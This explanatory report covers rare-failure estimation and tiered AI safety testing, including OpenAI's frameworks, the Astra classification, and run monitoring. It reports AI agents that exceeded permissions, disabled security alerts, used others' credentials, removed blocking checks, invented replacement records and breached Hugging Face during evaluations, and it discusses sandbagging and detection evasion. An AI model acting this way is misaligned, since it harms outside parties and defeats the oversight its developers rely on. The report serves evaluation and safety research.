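Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the general problem of *low probability estimation*, which is to estimate how often a random input will produce a given output when that happens too rarely to observe by sampling. They used tiny models so they could measure the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

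One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that make the rare output likely. A second group worked without searching for failing inputs. Its main method records the model's internal activity on random inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This can turn 65,536 runs into over 4 billion artificial records, which are realistic only if the two parts vary independently. Both approaches were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the second approach is still worth pursuing, because no search can cover all the inputs on which a model might behave catastrophically.

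Later work applies these ideas to full-length answers. Angell and colleagues make a less safe version of the model by altering its internal activity, draw answers from that version, and use importance sampling to correct for the change. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from a less safe version of the model, but mix it with the original in different proportions. Suppose the mixture complies with a harmful request 10 percent of the time when the original has a 50 percent share, 1 percent of the time at a 70 percent share, and 0.1 percent of the time at a 90 percent share. Continuing the trend gives about 0.03 percent for the original alone. For requests that a small Qwen model had refused 100 times in a row, the researchers predicted which ones it would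 comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs. The test measured how well the method ranks requests, so its probabilities could still be wrong.

A comment on the post describes how this extrapolation could fail. For example, the less safe version might insult users with one word, while the original usually uses another. Mixing in more of the less safe version would then make only the first word more common, so the trend would miss most of the original's insults.

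Both methods need access to the model's internals or its full output probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's replies. It finds the most extreme tenth of cases, for example, then searches near those for the most extreme tenth again, so that three stages reach events with a probability of one in a thousand. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often this happens in deployment.

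### Costs and gaps of the two shortcuts

If a run of the smaller model uses 1 unit and a full run uses 50, the wholesaler can screen all 10,000 scenarios with the smaller model for 10,000 units, plus the units needed to rerun flagged cases. Extrapolation can use far more. Measuring elicitation probabilities with 100 full runs of each of 1,000 scenarios would use 5 million units, ten times as many as running all 10,000 scenarios once in full. Even 100 runs per scenario is too few, because a scenario with a 0.1 percent chance of failure has a 90 percent chance of passing them all. Jones and colleagues avoided these repeated runs in most of their experiments by reading the probability of a fixed sentence directly from the model.

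The wholesaler could save runs by stopping early on scenarios unlikely to be among the ten worst, as Jones and colleagues suggest. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies the related problem of choosing which prompts to run more times after they pass a brief test. A graded score would save much more. If the wholesaler records how close each run came to the budget limit, one run of each scenario yields 1,000 scores for 50,000 units. Schwarzer and Niekum used such a score for an agent that had to avoid traps on a grid.

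| | Smaller model | Extrapolation from the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10,000 units plus reruns | 50,000 units with a graded score, millions with repeated pass-or-fail runs |
| Result | A list of scenarios to rerun | A forecast of how bad the worst scenario will be |
| Failures it cannot show | Those that need abilities or habits the smaller model lacks | Those whose cause is absent from the sample |

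Extrapolation cannot replace the screen, because the forecast doesn't identify which scenario will fail, but it can add information to the random audit. If none of the 300 audited scenarios overspends, a simple count shows only that there are probably fewer than 94 misses. The margins show how close the agents came to the limit and how often, and a line fitted to the smallest margins gives a forecast for the other 9,145 unflagged scenarios. If the audit happens to contain no scanned invoices, both the count and the forecast will be too optimistic.

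## Staged testing by AI developers and government institutes

The wholesaler screens scenarios for one set of agents. An AI developer also has to screen whole models, because experts can't spend months on every version it trains. It runs automated tests on each new model and uses the scores to decide whether to investigate further. A miss here is a model that has a dangerous ability but scores too low to be investigated.

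### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for these decisions. It covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The April 2025 version tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each area. A model reaches *High* if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by enabling people with only basic training to make known biological weapons. It reaches *Critical* if it creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI then requires safeguards even during development.

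OpenAI divides its tests into two tiers. *Scalable evaluations* are automated tests that measure something simpler than the danger itself. *Deep dives* take more work, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI uses both because it now releases models more often and wants tests that can keep up, with periodic deep dives to check them.

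A model goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI decides whether the rules cover it. They cover every frontier model (one of its most advanced) that it plans to release. They cover minor updates, and smaller models derived from larger ones, only if these show an unexpectedly large gain in ability.
2. Staff run the scalable evaluations. These have *indicative thresholds*, scores fixed in advance which suggest that the model may have reached High or Critical.
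3. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive.
4. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A high score doesn't automatically lead to a deep dive, because the group can accept the score and recommend safeguards immediately. A false alarm then leads to unnecessary safeguards instead of unnecessary tests. OpenAI reports making this choice before in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. The company treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even though it had no direct evidence that they had.

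If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group can end the process by recommending "no further action". It may still request a deep dive, but the procedure doesn't require one. OpenAI mentions periodic deep dives as a check on the automated tests, but the procedure includes no schedule for them and no random sampling of low-scoring models. Outside testing also depends partly on the automated scores, since OpenAI plans to seek it when it judges that a model needs deeper tests, for example because of its scores.

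A random audit of models would be much weaker than the wholesaler's audit of scenarios, because there are so few models. Suppose OpenAI investigated ten low-scoring models in depth and found all ten harmless. It could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 26 percent of such models are dangerous. OpenAI would probably learn more by auditing individual tasks. Experts could randomly sample the tasks that a model failed in the automated tests and try to get the model to complete them.

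### How far to trust a low score

OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision and high recall, although its rules for measuring capabilities give no figure for either. The rules include steps that should raise recall. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that they don't miss a dangerous capability because the model declined the task. They also use the model's most capable settings and the best available supporting software.

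OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better prompts and tools may later get more out of the same model. It also writes in its governance framework that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, while a high score doesn't prove that it has. Using a low score to clear a model is hard to reconcile with treating scores as lower bounds, because a lower bound can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

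A low score can rule out danger only if the indicative threshold includes a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60, and improved tools typically add 15 points in the year after release. The indicative threshold should then be 45 at most. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't state how large they are.

OpenAI's 2025 rules had no screening tier for some dangers. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can measure it and the risk meets certain other conditions. Several risks did not meet all the conditions, so OpenAI listed them for further research. One was *sandbagging*, where a model behaves differently in tests than in real conditions, which makes the tests invalid. Others were the ability to undermine safeguards and the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Under the rules, if a model may be sandbagging, staff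 should either find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

The governance framework adds three provisional tiers for loss of control. A model belongs in the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, so a screen is most likely to miss the models this tier is meant to identify. For harmful manipulation, such as influencing elections, OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

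### The escalation of Astra

The first version of Astra shows how the two tiers worked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), preliminary evaluations in August 2026 found large advances in coding and cybersecurity, and OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, continued its own tests, and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model before release.

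On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that, after further evaluations, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI imposed the strictest security requirements on Astra when it had only the preliminary results, before the extra tests turned "cannot rule out" into a firm classification. Acting early is sensible when further tests take weeks and the model could do damage in the meantime. The wholesaler might likewise suspend an agent's right to place orders while it investigates a flagged case. We can learn little about the screen's recall from Astra's case, however, because Astra had high scores.

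### Turning expensive findings into cheap tests

Besides ability, developers test *alignment*, which is whether a model behaves as they intend. OpenAI's December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence.

- **Fixed tests.** When OpenAI identifies a failure, it often builds a set of tasks to check for it in later models. The tests for its GPT-6.2 models examine, for example, whether agents ignore explicit prohibitions, hide obstacles from users, exceed their permissions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.
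- **Observation of real work.** OpenAI monitors models during training and when its own staff use them. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts.
- **Auditor agents.** These get a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour. They change the task or its surroundings, watch what the model does, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacements for lost records without telling the user.

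When the auditors find a failure that the fixed tests don't cover, OpenAI confirms it and builds a new fixed test. The auditors' findings therefore extend what the fixed tests cover, whereas in the wholesaler's pipeline information passes only from the screen to the full runs. If a full run showed the wholesaler's agents paying a forged invoice, the wholesaler could add fifty similar invoices to its screen, though this would help only if the screening agents can read them.

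The method has two weaknesses. Fixed tests can only check for failures that people have already found. Auditor agents search where failures seem likely, so the failures they find aren't a random sample, and testers can't use them to estimate how many remain.

OpenAI also compared results from fixed tests with real use. Models that reason a lot about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what OpenAI expected. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use the test to choose between two models, but not to predict how often either would ignore a warning.

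### Short tasks and long ones

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on both narrow cybersecurity tasks and a 32-step exercise in a simulated network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

Predicting such results from the narrow tasks would take far fewer resources. The table shows why this is difficult. Its figures are based on the assumption that every step is equally hard and succeeds or fails independently of the others.

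| Success rate on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

On 50 narrow tasks, a model with a 90 percent success rate would solve about 45, and one with a 96.3 percent rate about 48. Chance can move the first score by four tasks in either direction, so the scores would hardly distinguish the models. On the network, however, the second model would succeed ten times as often as the first. Once models solve nearly all the narrow tasks, their scores on those tasks are very little help in identifying which models can complete a long attack.

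Ten attempts on the network are not very informative either. Three successes are consistent with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent, which corresponds to a success rate per step of 92 to 99 percent. Counting how many of the 32 steps the model completes in each attempt would provide more information for the same money.

Real steps also differ in difficulty, and an agent can recover from a mistake or make an early one that spoils everything after it. Narrow tasks don't test this. To find out how well results on narrow tasks predict results on long ones, an evaluator would have to run many models on both and compare the rankings.

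*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes other problems with cheap cybersecurity tests. Benchmarks usually report a single run or an average, which hides the worst runs. Their tasks also go out of date. Cybench, for example, has 40 fixed challenges, and as solutions to such challenges appear online, newer models can learn them in training. The paper also cites an audit in which agents could cheat on every task in some well-known benchmarks.

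Memorised answers and cheating both raise scores, so in a test of dangerous abilities they lead to false alarms, which a deeper investigation can correct. Outdated tasks can also cause a test to miss dangerous abilities because they don't include newly discovered kinds of security flaw. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping one set of tasks unchanged, for comparisons over time, and regularly adding a second set based on recent flaws.

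### When a realistic test harms outsiders

To find out what a determined attacker could do with a model, testers remove its refusals, give it good tools and let it work in realistic surroundings. Each of these choices makes the model more dangerous if it acts outside the test.

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI found that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark, with their refusals reduced for the evaluation. Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* puts the number of companies at three. The evaluations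 had been misconfigured.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests come closer to measuring a rate. In July 2026, the institute made 122 runs in which agents had access to the live internet. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, or 8 percent. If the runs were comparable, the true rate is probably between 4 and 15 percent. At 8 percent, a tester who made ten such runs would have a 43 percent chance of seeing no unsanctioned action. A closed simulation might never show this behaviour, however many times it was run, because it contains no outside systems for the agents to affect.

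Realistic runs therefore reveal failures that cheaper ones can't, but they can also harm outsiders. When a full run cost 50 units and a miss cost 5,000, the wholesaler's threshold for flagging a scenario was a 1 percent chance of failure. If each full run also causes expected harm to outsiders worth 200 units, its total cost is 250 units and the threshold should be 5 percent. The wholesaler would then investigate fewer scenarios and miss more failures. If it ignores the harm because others bear it, it will make too many dangerous runs.

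Better containment can reduce this harm. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the test environment has to be more secure than the system the agent is supposed to attack, because otherwise breaking out of the test may be easier than passing it. They find that most current benchmarks rely on the agent's good behaviour instead. They suggest hiding secret values where an honest agent has no reason to look. If an agent reproduces one, the tester knows it went where it shouldn't. Testers could also pay, for example, up to $10,000 for an agent to attack the environment beforehand, and use the environment only if the attack fails.

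However, containment can make tests less realistic. An agent without internet access can't harm a real company, but testers also can't see whether it would try unless they emulate a convincing company for it to attack. They then face the problems of emulated tools, including models that recognise the test.

### Monitoring every run

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face incident by isolating its test environments more strictly and by monitoring the runs themselves. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring, which is itself a tiered pipeline:

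1. A cheap classifier inspects the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. If the classifier detects something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more and more computing power. They examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it calls in the safety, security and research teams.
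4. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Staff therefore treat an unresolved alarm as real, which is safer when a run could be damaging someone else's systems. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of generating the model's output. At that rate, the wholesaler's run of forty Astra agents would cost $13.80 instead of $11.50.

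The classifier can have blind spots, and it checks only the runs that OpenAI chooses to monitor. Before the incident, OpenAI focused on the work it considered most dangerous, the largest training runs and its staff's use of frontier models. It did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol was at the time. The choice of which runs to monitor was effectively an earlier screen, and nobody could evaluate it from the monitoring results.

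### Rules after August 2026

In the same August announcement, OpenAI promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework*, saying it needed a broader approach covering both training and release. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. When it classified Astra two weeks later, it still used the existing framework's Critical threshold.

OpenAI has since described parts of the new approach in separate posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about the risks. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides safeguards by stage: isolated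 environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release.

Under the 2025 procedure, low scores can be enough to end the investigation. In a safety case, a developer would have to explain why the tests would probably have detected any danger, and so would need evidence about the screen's recall.

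### A proposal for formal triage

OpenAI designs the tests in its system and decides what to investigate. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose giving this job to independent organisations. Their main concern is that developers test AI systems as if every user were a typical adult. They cite a voice assistant that told a ten-year-old in 2021 to touch a coin to a live plug.

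They divide users into six age groups and list five characteristics that affect how harmful a system's behaviour can be. These include how well users understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, and how much damage they can do by acting on a wrong answer. The proposal has three tiers:

1. Simulated users with different combinations of these characteristics continually test systems that are already in use.
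2. Experts investigate the cases that the simulations flag. Child psychologists handle those involving children, for example, and specialists in ageing handle those involving older people.
3. Monitors follow real use and compare each age group with its own normal pattern. A long session might be harmless for an adult but a sign of dependence in a teenager.

One very serious finding takes priority over many minor ones. The organisation reports its findings to the developer, regulators and cybersecurity authorities.

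Williams and Scurrell want evaluators to report *coverage*, the share of risks in their table that have a test, a normal value for comparison, and a threshold for escalation. The table marks 15 combinations of age group and characteristic as especially risky. An evaluator with all three elements for 12 of them could report 80 percent coverage, even if its tests caught none of the actual failures. Coverage can reveal that nobody has tested a system with older people in mind, but it cannot replace recall, the share of actual failures that the tests catch.

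The paper offers evidence of a problem but none that the three tiers would solve it. It cites a rise in reported AI incidents from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Some of that rise could come from better reporting or wider use of AI. Williams and Scurrell did not test the pipeline, and they leave to future research whether the tiers find different kinds of failure. They also leave open how to extend the framework to agents that act on their own, which they consider the most urgent technical challenge.

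The simulated users are probably the weakest part. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers represented some groups of adults worse than others, and a language model may be much worse at playing a six-year-old. If the simulated child recognises a suggestion as dangerous but a real child would follow it, the first tier won't flag the case for the experts. Monitoring might detect the problem later, but only after real children had been exposed to it. The experts could reduce this risk by spending part of their time on randomly chosen cases that the simulations did not flag.

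### What outsiders can check

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements to let four outside organisations examine its testing, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

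The assessors face limits on what they can publish. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when these restrictions affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

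Most of what the public currently knows about failures in testing comes from developers' voluntary disclosures. California has sued OpenAI and, according to ITPro, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet ruled on that allegation. Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate without the number of runs, so the British result of 10 in 122 is more useful than a longer list of disclosures.

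Developers rarely publish a miss rate for their screens. To do so, they would have to report how many low-scoring cases they examined in depth, how they chose them, and how many turned out to be dangerous. Sorokin and colleagues came close in their driving study but did not report the size of their sample.
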